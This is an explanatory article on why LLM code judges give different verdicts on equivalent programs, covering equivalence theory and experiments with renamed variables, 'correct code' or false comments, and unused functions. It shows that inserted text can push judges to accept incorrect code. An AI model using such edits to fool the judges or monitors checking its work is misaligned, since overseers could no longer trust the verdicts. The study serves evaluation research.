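# Why LLM judges disagree with themselves on equivalent programs: failure to recognise equivalence or dependence on incidental text

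## What an LLM judge of code does, and when two programs are equivalent

An LLM judge of code is a large language model (LLM) that reads a program and rates it or decides whether to accept it, usually without running it. Developers use such judges to choose among candidate programs, to screen changes before human review, and to score systems that write code. A judge sometimes accepts one program and rejects another that does the same thing. This can happen because the judge failed to work out what one of the programs does, or because its verdict was influenced by names and comments, which have no effect when the program runs. Fixing the first fault requires better reasoning about code, while renaming the variables before judging might be enough to fix the second.

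### What the judge receives and returns

*From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 42 studies of LLM judges in software engineering, describes a judge as a function. Its inputs are the item to judge, which may be one program, a pair or a longer list; the criteria, such as correctness or readability; and sometimes a reference, such as a program that already fulfils the task. Its output is a score, a ranking or a choice, sometimes with an explanation.

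*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang et al., 2025) used about the simplest version of an LLM judge. The judges, models from 2024 and early 2025 such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, received a task description and one program. They were instructed to identify the intended behaviour, reason through the logic, possibly simulating parts of it, and finish with one word, "correct" or "incorrect".

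By September 2026 judges were given more material, but the set-up was much the same. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) gave GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 the name of a code repository, an issue (a report of something to fix) and a patch (a proposed change to the code). The judges returned a rationale of two to five sentences, a verdict of RESOLVED or NOT_RESOLVED, and a probability that the patch resolves the issue. The prompt said that a patch resolves an issue only if the repository's tests for it would pass. The judges saw neither those tests nor the rest of the repository, so they had to predict from the text whether the tests would pass.

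Some judges can also use tools. The judge in *Dockerless* (2026) explores the repository through tool calls before it gives a verdict. In a case that He and colleagues mention, a tool for running code raised a judge's agreement with the known answers from below 42% to about 72%.

Where good tests exist, running them is a more direct check than asking an LLM judge. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that a test suite's pass or fail result is widely considered the most reliable reward for training coding agents on repository issues, though wrong programs can pass and right ones can fail. But someone has to write the tests and set up an environment to run the program, and He and colleagues note that test cases are particularly hard to construct for jobs like web scraping or training an AI model. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) adds that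 running tests becomes resource-intensive when a model produces many candidates. A judge needs only the text, but *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) cautions that checking without execution can be less reliable and is sometimes sensitive to style and other surface features unrelated to whether the code works.

In many benchmarks, the judge compares programs instead of giving a verdict on one. In the code-generation task of *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the judge sees one program that passed every unit test and another that failed at least one test, and has to pick the correct program. A comparative verdict depends on the rival program and also, as Jiang and colleagues found with models from 2024 and 2025, on the order in which the two appear. Self-disagreement is easier to define when the judge sees a single program.

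### A running example in five versions

One example task is to write a Python function `sum_even` that takes a list of integers and returns the sum of the even ones. The expression `x % 2` gives the remainder after dividing `x` by 2, so it is 0 for even numbers. The original solution is a plain loop.

```python
def sum_even(numbers):
    total = 0
    for x in numbers:
        if x % 2 == 0:
            total += x
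    return total
```

The second version has neutral names, which tell a reader nothing.

```python
def sum_even(v0):
    v1 = 0
    for v2 in v0:
        if v2 % 2 == 0:
            v1 += v2
    return v1
```

The third has a misleading name. The running total is now `odd_total`, although it still collects even numbers.

```python
def sum_even(numbers):
    odd_total = 0
    for x in numbers:
        if x % 2 == 0:
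            odd_total += x
    return odd_total
```

The fourth is a restructured version, with Python's built-in `sum` applied to a generator, an expression that produces values one at a time.

```python
def sum_even(numbers):
    return sum(x for x in numbers if x % 2 == 0)
```

The fifth is a near-miss program, whose text is almost unchanged but whose behaviour differs. It keeps every original name but adds up the odd numbers.

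```python
def sum_even(numbers):
    total = 0
    for x in numbers:
        if x % 2 == 1:
            total += x
    return total
```

For the list `[1, 2, 3, 4]` the near-miss returns 4 and the other four return 6. For `[2, 1, 1]` all five return 2, so the wrong program would pass a test suite containing only that list.

### Behavioural equivalence, and why no algorithm decides it in general

Two programs are behaviourally equivalent if, for every input, they give the same outputs and have the same effects. Effects include what a program prints, what it writes to files, what errors it raises and whether it stops.

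The task usually determines which inputs count as "every input". For lists of integers, the loop and the restructured version always agree. For large floating-point numbers, they can return different results, because since version 3.12 Python's `sum` has used a more accurate method for floats than adding them one at a time. Calling the neutral version with `sum_even(numbers=[1, 2])` raises an error because its parameter is now `v0`. The first four versions are equivalent as long as callers pass a list of integers by position.

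Anyone can check that by hand for a function of this size, but no algorithm can check it for all programs. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation. If a question is about what a program does, rather than how its text looks, and the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, then no algorithm answers it correctly for every program.

The sum function shows why no algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. Let M be any program that needs no input and has no visible effects, and suppose we call M on the first line of `sum_even` and ignore what it returns. The new function behaves exactly like the original if M finishes, and never returns if M runs forever. An algorithm that decided equivalence for any two programs would therefore also decide whether any such M stops. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm solves.

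The theorem rules out a general method for deciding equivalence, but it doesn't prevent us from deciding particular pairs. Any judge or checking tool must get some pairs wrong or leave some undecided, but that is a poor explanation for an error on a short loop. Moon and colleagues gave their judges solutions to beginners' programming contests, which are far from the cases that make the problem undecidable.

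### Alpha-equivalence and variable capture

Some equivalences can be recognised from the program text alone. Two programs are alpha-equivalent if consistently renaming bound variables turns one into the other. A variable is bound when the program introduces it, as a parameter or a local variable, and free when its meaning comes from outside. In the restructured version, `numbers` and `x` are bound, while `sum` is free because Python supplies it. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* that behavioural equivalence is undecidable in general, but syntactic analysis can determine alpha-equivalence, essentially by tracing each variable to the place that introduces it.

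The term "alpha-equivalence" comes from lambda calculus, a minimal notation for functions in which `λx. x` is the function that returns its argument. *A Simple Formalization of Alpha-Equivalence* (Apinis and Ahman, 2025) gives `λx. λy. y` and `λa. λb. b` as an example. Both take two arguments and return the second.

The renaming step itself is alpha-conversion, and it has a condition attached. In the rule of the logician Alonzo Church, which Apinis and Ahman recount, the new name must not already occur in the term. The function `λx. y` shows why. It ignores its argument and returns `y`, a value from outside. Rename `x` to `y` and the result is `λy. y`, which returns its argument. The renamed parameter has captured the free variable. Python programs can break in the same way, for instance if someone renames the parameter of the restructured version to `sum`:

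```python
def sum_even(sum):
    return sum(x for x in sum if x % 2 == 0)
```

Now `sum` refers to the list in both places, and Python stops with an error because a list is not a function. Two bound variables can also collide. If `total` in the original loop becomes `x`, the loop overwrites the running total at every step, and the function returns 8 for `[1, 2, 3, 4]`. An experimenter who renames variables carelessly may therefore give the judge an incorrect program and count its correct rejection as a mistake by the judge.

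A Python program can build a variable's name as a string while it runs and look the variable up by that string, so even a careful renaming may change the program's behaviour. Miceli-Barone and colleagues point out that checking for this is again undecidable in general, but that the practice is rare enough to ignore.

| Version | Result for `[1, 2, 3, 4]` | Relation to the original | Right verdict |
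|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | identical | correct |
| Neutral names | 6 | alpha-equivalent | correct |
| Misleading names | 6 | alpha-equivalent | correct |
| Restructured | 6 | behaviourally equivalent only | correct |
| Near-miss | 4 | not equivalent | incorrect |

### The invariance requirement

Write J(t, P) for the verdict a judge gives on program P for task t. The invariance requirement is:

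If P and P′ are behaviourally equivalent, then J(t, P) = J(t, P′).

Whether a program is correct depends on the task and on what the program does. Equivalent programs do the same thing, so either both are correct or neither is, and a judge that gives them different verdicts is wrong about one of them. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) similarly defines a judge's robustness as giving the same verdict when a program is changed without altering its meaning. None of the six models that Moon and colleagues tested met this standard.

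A verdict flip occurs when a judge gives different verdicts on two equivalent programs. Some flips are due to chance, because LLMs usually choose their words with some randomness and can give the same program a different verdict when they judge it again. The noise floor is the rate at which verdicts on the same program change in this way. Moon and colleagues set the randomness to zero and still averaged three runs for the commercial models to allow for small variations.

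A judge can be invariant without being accurate. For example, a judge that rejects every program satisfies the invariance requirement but is useless. The example therefore includes a near-miss as the fifth version. The verdict should stay the same across the first four versions and change at the fifth.

The requirement applies only to verdicts on correctness. It does not apply to criteria such as readability and efficiency, which He and colleagues class as quality rather than functionality. A judge of readability should mark the neutral version down, since `v1` is a worse name than `total`. If the task sets a time limit, speed can also matter to correctness, and two programs with identical outputs may deserve different verdicts. Moon and colleagues avoided this by counting programs as incorrect only if they had produced a wrong answer, and leaving out those that had run out of time or memory.

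Renaming can change a program's behaviour when the task prescribes the name. All five versions keep the name `sum_even` because the task requires it and other code will call the function by it. Renaming the function to `f` would break those calls, so the renamed program would not be equivalent. This is easy to overlook when a script renames every identifier. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026), an LLM rewrote code for readability without seeing the tests, and the researchers needed a heuristic to restore the names used in the tests.

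Tests sometimes require a detail that the task never specified, such as a new function's name or the exact wording of an error message. Li dealt with this problem when checking the test results with a separate model, GPT-5.5, which also received the maintainers' own patch and tests. Li instructed the model to answer CORRECT if a patch fixed the issue as described and would fail only because of such a detail, and to report the tests as overspecified.

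### Equivalence failure and string dependence

An equivalence failure is a flip that occurs because the judge does not work out that the two forms behave the same. A judge of single programs never sees the two side by side, so the failure lies in how it reads one of them. Suppose it accepts the original loop but rejects the restructured version, and its rationale describes the generator as passing `sum` a list of true and false values. The judge has misread the construction, and would presumably do so whatever the variables were called. If it had worked out each program's behaviour correctly, its verdicts would have agreed without any comparison.

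String dependence means that particular names, comments or other incidental text change the verdict. Incidental text is text that can change without affecting the program's behaviour. Suppose the judge accepts the original and the neutral version but rejects the one with `odd_total`, complaining that the function sums odd numbers. Accepting the neutral version shows that the judge can follow the loop without helpful names, so only the name `odd_total` is left to explain the rejection. Comments can have the same effect. Moon and colleagues inserted comments saying that an expert or a novice had written the program, or that it was correct.

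The near-miss can also expose string dependence. A judge that accepts it may have relied on the name `sum_even` instead of reading the condition, though it may also have overlooked a single digit. An extreme case is a scorer that only compares text. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) mentions earlier work that used one, rewarding a model's patches by their textual similarity to a reference patch. Such a scorer would rate the near-miss far above the correct, restructured version, because the near-miss differs from the original loop by only one character.

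Relying on a name is sometimes reasonable. *Agentic Code Reasoning* also reports that Claude Opus 4.5, when checking patches for equivalence, sometimes guessed what a library function did from its name because the source code was unavailable. The name was then much of the available evidence, whereas a judge of `sum_even` can read the whole function.

A likely cause of string dependence is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on correlations that hold in its training data but not outside it, instead of the rule that produced them. In published code, a variable called `odd_total` nearly always holds a total of odd numbers, so a model can do well by relying on the name until someone renames the variable. Miceli-Barone and colleagues gave this explanation for why models of early 2023, including GPT-4, preferred the usual use of `len` and `print` even after a line of code had swapped the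 two functions.

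## How often verdicts change on equivalent programs

Two experiments have tested whether LLM judges of code give equivalent programs the same verdict. Moon and colleagues changed only names, comments or code that never runs. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, renamed a variable in some programs and rearranged the statements of others. All six judges in the first experiment and both judges in the second changed some of their verdicts.

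### Names, comments and code that never runs

Moon and colleagues took their programs from the AtCoder Beginner Contest, a programming competition whose entries are available in a public collection called CodeNet. For each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go) they picked 200 problems, with one correct and one incorrect submission per problem, which makes 2,000 programs. They deleted the contestants' comments and then made six edited versions of each program:

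- a comment at the top reading "correct code"
- a comment at the top saying that an expert wrote the program and that it works
- a comment at the top saying that a novice wrote it and that it may not work
- two or three false comments about what the code does, written by OpenAI's o4-mini
- a random string of 24 letters in place of each variable and parameter name
- one extra function that nothing calls, taken from a correct solution to another contest problem

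The researchers compiled every edited program, and three of them checked by hand that o4-mini had added only comments. For Python, compiling checks little more than syntax, so it could have missed a renaming that broke a program only at runtime. Random 24-letter names make accidental collisions very unlikely, though.

The table gives the Python results. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of correct programs the judge accepted, and the second is the percentage of incorrect programs it rejected.

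| Version | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.7 / 63.1 | 42.2 / 92.7 | 79.7 / 63.5 | 64.2 / 80.7 | 49.0 / 83.5 | 12.0 / 94.7 |
| Random names | 87.3 / 55.4 | 43.0 / 90.0 | 84.3 / 51.8 | 73.0 / 69.0 | 50.0 / 81.9 | 19.0 / 92.8 |
| "correct code" | 92.2 / 51.0 | 53.7 / 85.2 | 88.1 / 51.8 | 82.8 / 65.3 | 83.3 / 58.1 | 46.4 / 71.8 |
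| False comments | 60.5 / 82.5 | 17.2 / 96.8 | 68.8 / 76.5 | 48.7 / 85.5 | 24.5 / 93.0 | 2.0 / 99.0 |
| Unused function | 77.7 / 67.2 | 33.8 / 95.2 | 81.6 / 56.8 | 60.7 / 80.2 | 44.4 / 82.8 | 5.9 / 96.8 |

An invariant judge would have the same two figures in every row of its column. With random names, all six judges accepted more of both the correct and the incorrect Python programs. Across all judges and languages, 80% of the shifts after renaming were towards acceptance.

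Some edits changed accuracy much more than others. Averaged over all judges and languages, renaming changed accuracy by 4.3 percentage points, up or down. False comments changed it by 15.3 points, the novice comments by 5.6 and the unused function by 3.1. From the published accuracies, the average works out to about 16 points for "correct code" and less than 2 points for the expert comments. This difference is odd because the expert comments also stated that the program worked. GPT-4o's largest drop came from false comments in Java, which reduced the share of correct programs it accepted from 86.5% to 59.8%.

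False comments shifted the larger model more than the smaller one in both families. The average shift was 20.8 points for GPT-4o and 16.1 for GPT-4o mini, and 19.1 for Llama 70B and 11.7 for Llama 8B. Llama 8B's figure is low partly because it accepted only 12% of the correct Python programs without the false comments, so its acceptance rate could not fall much further.

These changes in accuracy don't show how many verdicts flipped. For Gemini on Python, random names added about 9 acceptances among the 200 correct programs and 23 among the 200 incorrect ones, so at least 32 of the 400 verdicts (8%) changed. The true number could be much higher, since flips in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-4o accepted about 173 of the 200 correct Java programs in their original form and about 170 with random names. That difference could come from three new rejections, or from 30 new rejections and 27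 new acceptances.

Moon and colleagues also reproduce some of the judges' rationales. One task asks how many power strips are needed to get a given number of sockets, and the incorrect program prints 0 in some cases where the answer is 1. The judge identified this error and rejected the program. When the comment "correct code" was placed at the top, the judge still wrote that the output should logically be 1, but its verdict was "correct". With random names, the judge wrote that the program was right to print 0.

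The other printed case is a correct program whose formula ends in `- 1 + 5`. The judge accepted the original. It rejected the versions with false comments, a novice comment and an unused function, each time on the grounds that the formula should have ended in `+ 4`, which is equivalent. The added text triggered these flips, which points to dependence on incidental text, but the stated reason is a failure to recognise an equivalence. These examples are hand-picked, so we can't infer from them how common either pattern is.

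### Longer names, more unused functions and a prompt for test cases

Three follow-up experiments used only Gemini 2.0 Flash and Python. In the first, Moon and colleagues varied the length of the random names from 1 to 48 characters. With one-character names, the judge was stricter than on the original programs. With longer names, it was more lenient towards both correct and incorrect programs, and this leniency grew with length. A human reader would presumably find 48-character random names harder to follow and have less confidence in the program.

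The second follow-up added more functions that nothing calls.

| Unused functions | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.7% | 63.5% |
| 1 | 81.6% | 56.8% |
| 2 | 82.8% | 60.3% |
| 4 | 85.0% | 49.8% |
| 6 | 88.2% | 44.9% |
| 8 | 89.3% | 46.7% |

Adding eight unused functions made a program about six times its original length, and the judge accepted more than half of the incorrect programs. In the main experiment, adding a single unused function did not shift verdicts consistently in either direction. The paper suggests that the extra function sometimes made the program look incomplete or incoherent, which may have offset the benefit of length.

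They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of an edit from the effect of making the program longer. LLM judges of ordinary prose are known to favour longer answers, and unused functions always add length. The 24-letter names have the same problem, although the authors mention it only for edits such as unused functions. The two-character result suggests that length isn't the whole explanation, because names that short can't add much text. How much they add depends on the original names, and contestants often use very short ones, as in the power-strip program, which has `n`, `m`, `i` and `count`.

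The third follow-up changed the prompt instead of the programs. The judge first wrote at least three test cases from the task description, each with an input and an expected output. It then received those tests along with the program and had to reason through them without running the code. The average shift across the six edits fell from 5.2 to 4.2 points on correct programs and from 8.4 to 4.1 on incorrect ones.

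Most of this improvement came from a smaller effect of false comments, which lowered acceptance of correct programs by 10.8 points under the ordinary prompt but only 3.3 under the test-case prompt. Renaming still raised acceptance of correct programs by 5.7 points, compared with 4.7 before. The judge's average accuracy on the unedited programs also fell from 71.6% to 66.75%, mainly because it now accepted only 63.8% of the correct ones. It may have rejected correct programs because it sometimes wrote a wrong expected output, or made a mistake tracing the program by hand, and took the resulting mismatch for a bug.

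### Equivalent rewrites and mutants of accepted programs

Crupi and colleagues used CoderEval, a benchmark of Java and Python functions, many of which rely on other code in a project or on outside libraries. They removed 86 of its 460 problems because the reference solution failed the tests or an empty or dummy function passed them. Eight models, all first released in 2023, wrote solutions to the remaining problems and judged their own solutions, one another's, and the human-written reference solutions.

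GPT-4-turbo was the best of the eight judges, but its verdicts agreed only weakly with the test results. Its Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. It accepted 72% of the correct Java functions and 50% of the incorrect ones, compared with 46% and 35% in Python.

Because these acceptance rates are so close together, the judge may have accepted programs by luck rather than by understanding them. To check, the researchers selected 332 functions, 236 in Java and 96 in Python, that passed their tests and that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted. For each function, they made an equivalent rewrite and a mutant, which is a copy with a small automatic edit meant to introduce a bug. To make each rewrite, they tried six operators in a fixed order and applied the first one that fitted the function.

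| Operator, in order of priority | What it does | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop exchange | turns a `for` loop into a `while` loop, or the reverse | 59 | 3 |
| Reorder condition | swaps the two branches of an `if` statement | 45 | 23 |
| Permute statement | swaps two statements that don't depend on each other | 45 | 30 |
| Boolean exchange | negates a true-or-false variable and adjusts its uses | 0 | 2 |
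| Variable renaming | renames one local variable to `var` | 42 | 23 |
| Dead code insertion | adds a statement with no effect on behaviour | 45 | 15 |

Reordering the condition in the `sum_even` example would give this:

```python
def sum_even(numbers):
    total = 0
    for x in numbers:
        if x % 2 != 0:
            pass
        else:
            total += x
    return total
```

GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of the Java rewrites and 36% of the Python ones, although it had accepted every original. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected 46% in Java and 54% in Python. The Python figures come from only 96 programs, so each is uncertain by about ten points either way.

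Both judges did much better on the mutants, each rejecting at least 88% of them in both languages. In Python, GPT-4-turbo rejected 97% of the mutants and 36% of the equivalent rewrites. A judge that rejected altered programs indiscriminately would have rejected both kinds equally often, so GPT-4-turbo's verdicts did depend on what the programs do.

The mutant results are hard to reconcile with GPT-4-turbo's earlier acceptance of 50% of incorrect Java functions, but the mutants were probably easier to judge. When Crupi and colleagues reviewed a sample of wrongly accepted functions from all eight judges, 37% contained a bug that the judge had missed, such as a missing null check. In another 32%, the judge didn't know that the solution needed particular code from the surrounding project. It is harder to notice that something is missing than that an operator has been swapped for the wrong one.

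They also reviewed functions the judge had wrongly rejected. In 33% of these, the judge had criticised statements that weren't in the program or reported features as missing when they were there. In 19% it had misunderstood a statement. Errors like these could produce equivalence failures, but the review covered the original functions and not the rewrites, so it doesn't show why the verdicts changed.

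GPT-4-turbo accepted about 53% of the human-written Java functions, all of which passed their tests, compared with 72% of all correct Java functions. The paper suggests that human code looks less natural to a language model, which would make the gap an effect of coding style. Problem difficulty may explain it just as well, because the models' correct solutions presumably come from the easier problems, while the human solutions cover all of them.

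### What each experiment can attribute to a cause

The way Crupi and colleagues selected their programs affects the 21% and 36% flip rates, which otherwise look like a more direct answer than changes in accuracy. The judge had accepted every original, so a verdict could only flip from acceptance to rejection. Some of those acceptances may have been borderline, and the judge might have rejected the same text on a second reading. The judge didn't reread the unchanged programs, so we don't know how often it would reverse itself on identical text or how much of the 21% this accounts for.

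Moon and colleagues included programs regardless of the judge's first verdict, so chance flips go in both directions and mostly cancel out in the accuracy figures. Flips caused by the edit also cancel out when they go in opposite directions. A consistent shift towards acceptance across many judges and languages is therefore good evidence that the edit had an effect, but it doesn't show how many verdicts flipped.

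The flip counts also pool different kinds of rewrite, with no separate rate for each operator. GPT-4-turbo flips on about 50 Java programs and 35 Python programs. Only 42 Java and 23 Python programs had a renamed variable, so renaming can't explain all the flips. But renaming and dead code together cover 87 Java and 38 Python programs, and the four structural operators cover 149 and 58, so either group alone could account for all the flips. The totals therefore don't show how the flips divide between the two groups.

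Separate flip rates for renamed and restructured functions would help, but a difference between them could still come from the functions rather than the type of change. The operators were tried in a fixed order, so a function got a renamed variable only if none of the structural operators fitted it. The renamed functions are therefore likely to be simpler than the restructured ones.

The contest experiment avoids this problem because it applies every edit to the same programs and reports the results for each edit separately. None of the edits rearranges the working code, so the experiment doesn't test how judges handle restructured programs. Its renaming also removes names that may have helped the judge follow the program, replaces them with strange-looking strings, and usually makes the program longer. A verdict could therefore change because the judge needs helpful names to work out what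 a loop does, or because it favours long identifiers.

### Judges released in 2026

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of either experiment on judges released that year. Moon and colleagues published their study in conference proceedings in March 2026, but its judges are models from 2024 and early 2025. The percentages above are therefore not estimates for current judges.

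In the closest work from 2026, Zhao and colleagues gave three judges, two small Qwen models and one GPT model, pairs of candidate solutions and added notes about the candidates to the prompt. One note said that 90% of developers in a pilot had preferred the first candidate's style. Another attributed the first candidate to a well-known model. A note about formatting and trivia caused the GPT judge's largest drop in accuracy, from 77.46% to 62.51% when choosing between unit tests. This is evidence that judges still respond to irrelevant text, but the study changed only text outside the program.

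In the same study, the researchers show the judge an identical case twice, in separate sessions, and count how often the two verdicts agree. The rate of disagreement is the noise floor, which one could subtract from a flip rate as a rough correction. Both older experiments would have benefited from this check.

Other recent studies address different questions. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) cite earlier work for the claim that judges react to renamed variables, but in their own experiments they try to use a model's internal signals to predict when its verdict is wrong. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) evaluates Claude 5.5 models on patches that look plausible but are wrong, varying how much the models reason and giving them tools for running tests.

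*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) uses equivalent rewrites, but asks models to predict a program's output on a given input. The models mostly gave consistent answers, with a few unexpected exceptions, notably among frontier models. This is mildly encouraging for judges, although judging is harder because it requires deciding whether a program is right for every input the task allows, rather than tracing a single run.

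## Why a changed verdict does not reveal its cause

A verdict flip shows that a judge has made a mistake, but not why. Several faults can produce the same flip, and an edit as simple as renaming a variable can trigger more than one of them.

### A verdict score with three parts

Suppose a judge gives each program a score and accepts it if the score is above zero. A simple model adds up three terms:

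score = evidence + text pull + noise

The evidence is what the judge has inferred about the program's behaviour, and it is positive if that behaviour seems to fit the task. The text pull is the direct effect of incidental text. For example, a comment reading "correct code" might raise the score although it gives no information about what the program does. The noise is whatever differs when the judge reads the same program again. Real LLMs may not have such a score, but the sum is a convenient way to sort the possible causes.

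For two equivalent programs, the change in score is the sum of the changes in evidence, text pull and noise. A judge that understood both programs perfectly would have the same evidence for each, so an equivalence failure is a change in evidence. The simplest form of string dependence is a change in text pull.

Suppose a judge gives the original `sum_even` a score of +0.5 and the version with neutral names a score of −0.1. The drop of 0.6 could come entirely from the evidence, if the judge failed to track which variable held the total. It could equally come from the text pull, if the judge treats names like `v1` as a sign of poor code, or from noise, or from any mixture of these that adds up to −0.6. In practice the experimenter sees only an acceptance and a rejection, not the scores.

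A program with a score of +2 would still be accepted after the same drop. Flip rates therefore depend on how many borderline programs are in the test set, and two judges equally sensitive to names can have quite different flip rates.

### Renaming also affects the evidence

Renaming variables leaves a program's structure alone, but it can make the program harder to follow as well as change the incidental text that may sway a judge. A name like `total` is a reminder of what the variable holds on every line where it appears. With `v1`, the judge has to keep track of that itself. If it confuses `v1` with `v2` halfway through a loop, it has misread the program, and the changed verdict is a failure to recognise equivalence, caused by the new names.

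*An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025) tested 18 models on 1,051 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, renaming the variables in four ways that left the mathematics and the answer unchanged. The table gives the accuracy of two of the models and illustrates the renamings with one problem's variable V. The last column gives the share of problems that models solved in the original form but failed after renaming, pooled across all 18 models.

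| Names | New name for V | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | Solved, then failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | `V` | 78.4% | 51.5% | |
| Descriptive | `volume` | 75.2% | 52.8% | 30.0% |
| Unrelated words | `calendar` | 74.3% | 47.6% | 33.6% |
| Misleading | `surfacearea` | 72.8% | 49.5% | 35.7% |
| Random letters | `mnbvcxza` | 72.9% | 46.8% | 35.7% |

The last column shows that even when the new names were helpful, the models failed 30% of the problems they had solved with the original names, although o3's overall accuracy rose slightly. Much of that 30% is probably run-to-run variation, since the main experiment asked each question only once. In a follow-up with four of the models, the researchers repeated renamed problems that a model had failed after solving the original, and the models solved about a quarter of them. The gap of nearly 6 points between descriptive names and random letters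 is a better guide to how much a helpful name contributes.

To find out what goes wrong, Hao and colleagues took each solution to a renamed problem, translated the names back, and compared it with the same model's correct solution to the original problem. Failed solutions shared fewer words with that correct solution than successful ones did, by an average of 0.75 standard deviations. Overlap with an expert's solution differed by only 0.23 standard deviations. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the models have only a weak grasp of which new name stands for which quantity.

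Confusion between variables is a plausible cause, but nobody counted how often it occurred. A failed attempt tends to differ from a successful one whatever caused the failure. Some failures also do not look like confusion. With misleading names, 63% of Claude Opus 4's failures were very short answers (under 200 characters or less than a quarter as long as its earlier solution), which suggests that it gave up.

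The effect persists in newer models. In a smaller check on 85 problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy fell from 58.8% to 47.1% with random letters. Solving a Putnam problem is a different task from judging a program, but both require tracking variables over many steps, so a judge could plausibly make tracking errors too.

### Discrimination and leniency

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, can separate the published accuracies into two measures: how well a judge distinguishes correct programs from incorrect ones (discrimination) and how readily it accepts programs of either kind (leniency).

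The method assumes that the judge's scores for correct programs form a bell curve, and that its scores for incorrect programs form another bell curve of the same width, centred lower down. The judge accepts everything above a cutoff. Let H be the share of correct programs it accepts and F the share of incorrect programs it accepts. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

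d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. It is zero for a judge that can't tell the two kinds apart. The criterion, c, is the cutoff's position relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative c means the judge leans towards accepting.

In the experiment by Moon and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 79.7% of the correct Python programs and 36.5% of the incorrect ones. Since z(0.797) is 0.831 and z(0.365) is −0.345, d′ is 1.18 and c is −0.24. With random names, the judge accepted 84.3% of the correct programs and 48.2% of the incorrect ones, which gives a d′ of 1.05 and a c of −0.48. We calculated these d′ and c values, and the others in this table, from the published rates.

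| Version judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.18 | −0.24 |
| Random names | 1.05 | −0.48 |
| "correct code" | 1.23 | −0.57 |
| False comments | 1.21 | +0.12 |
| Eight unused functions | 1.16 | −0.66 |

Renaming mainly changed the judge's leniency. Discrimination (d′) fell by 0.12, which could easily be chance, because with 200 programs of each kind each d′ has a standard error of about 0.14. The measure of leniency, c, moved by 0.24 and has a standard error of about 0.07. The other edits also mainly changed leniency. Even false comments about what the code does made the judge much stricter but left its discrimination about the same.

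A text pull that is the same for every program would move c and leave d′ unchanged. But that pattern alone does not show that renaming hardly affected Gemini's understanding and acted almost entirely through the text pull.

### Losing track can also make a judge more lenient

A judge that can't follow a program still has to answer "correct" or "incorrect". If it finds no definite bug, it may say "correct". The more often it fails to follow the program, the more programs it accepts, both correct and incorrect, and c falls even though the text doesn't directly bias the verdict.

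This explanation fits the figures for Gemini just as well. Suppose that random names made the judge fail to follow one program in five, that it accepted all of those, and that it judged the rest as before. It would accept 0.8 × 79.7% + 20% = 83.8% of the correct programs and 0.8 × 36.5% + 20% = 49.2% of the incorrect ones. Its d′ would be 1.00 and its c would be −0.48.

| | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted |
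|---|---|---|
| Original names, observed | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| Random names, observed | 84.3% | 48.2% |
| Random names, if only the text pull changed | 85.7% | 45.7% |
| Random names, if the judge lost track of one in five | 83.8% | 49.2% |

We chose the size of the text pull and the figure of one in five to fit the data, so the close match isn't evidence for either explanation. Both explanations come within about three points of the judge's results, which is roughly the sampling error. Giving every program neutral names before judging might help if the text pull is responsible, provided all the programs then receive the same pull, but it could make things worse if the judge is losing track.

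A lower d′ also does not have to mean that the judge understands the programs less well. Random names can raise some programs' scores and lower others', which spreads the scores out and makes the two distributions overlap more. This lowers d′ even if the judge works out each program's behaviour as well as before.

### Run-to-run noise

Noise is the easiest rival explanation to check, because the experimenter only has to ask the judge again. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) did this with judges of safety rather than code. The judges read a record of an AI agent's actions and a written policy, then decided whether the behaviour was safe.

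The researchers reworded the policy without changing the record, for instance by replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from" or by moving the exceptions to the front. They kept a rewording only if all three annotators agreed that it preserved the policy's meaning. Each judge also received the original prompt three times, with the randomness setting at zero. The rate at which these repeats disagreed is the noise floor, which Weng and colleagues call jitter. They subtracted jitter from the flip rate to get the excess flips.

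| Judge | Disagreement between repeats | Excess flips after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% |

Adding the two columns gives the raw flip rate, about 8% for GPT-5.4-mini and 4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. After the correction, Haiku's excess is statistically significant, while GPT-5.4-mini's is too small to distinguish from zero, even though GPT-5.4-mini looks about twice as sensitive to wording on raw flips. Setting the randomness to zero evidently doesn't make a judge give the same verdict every time.

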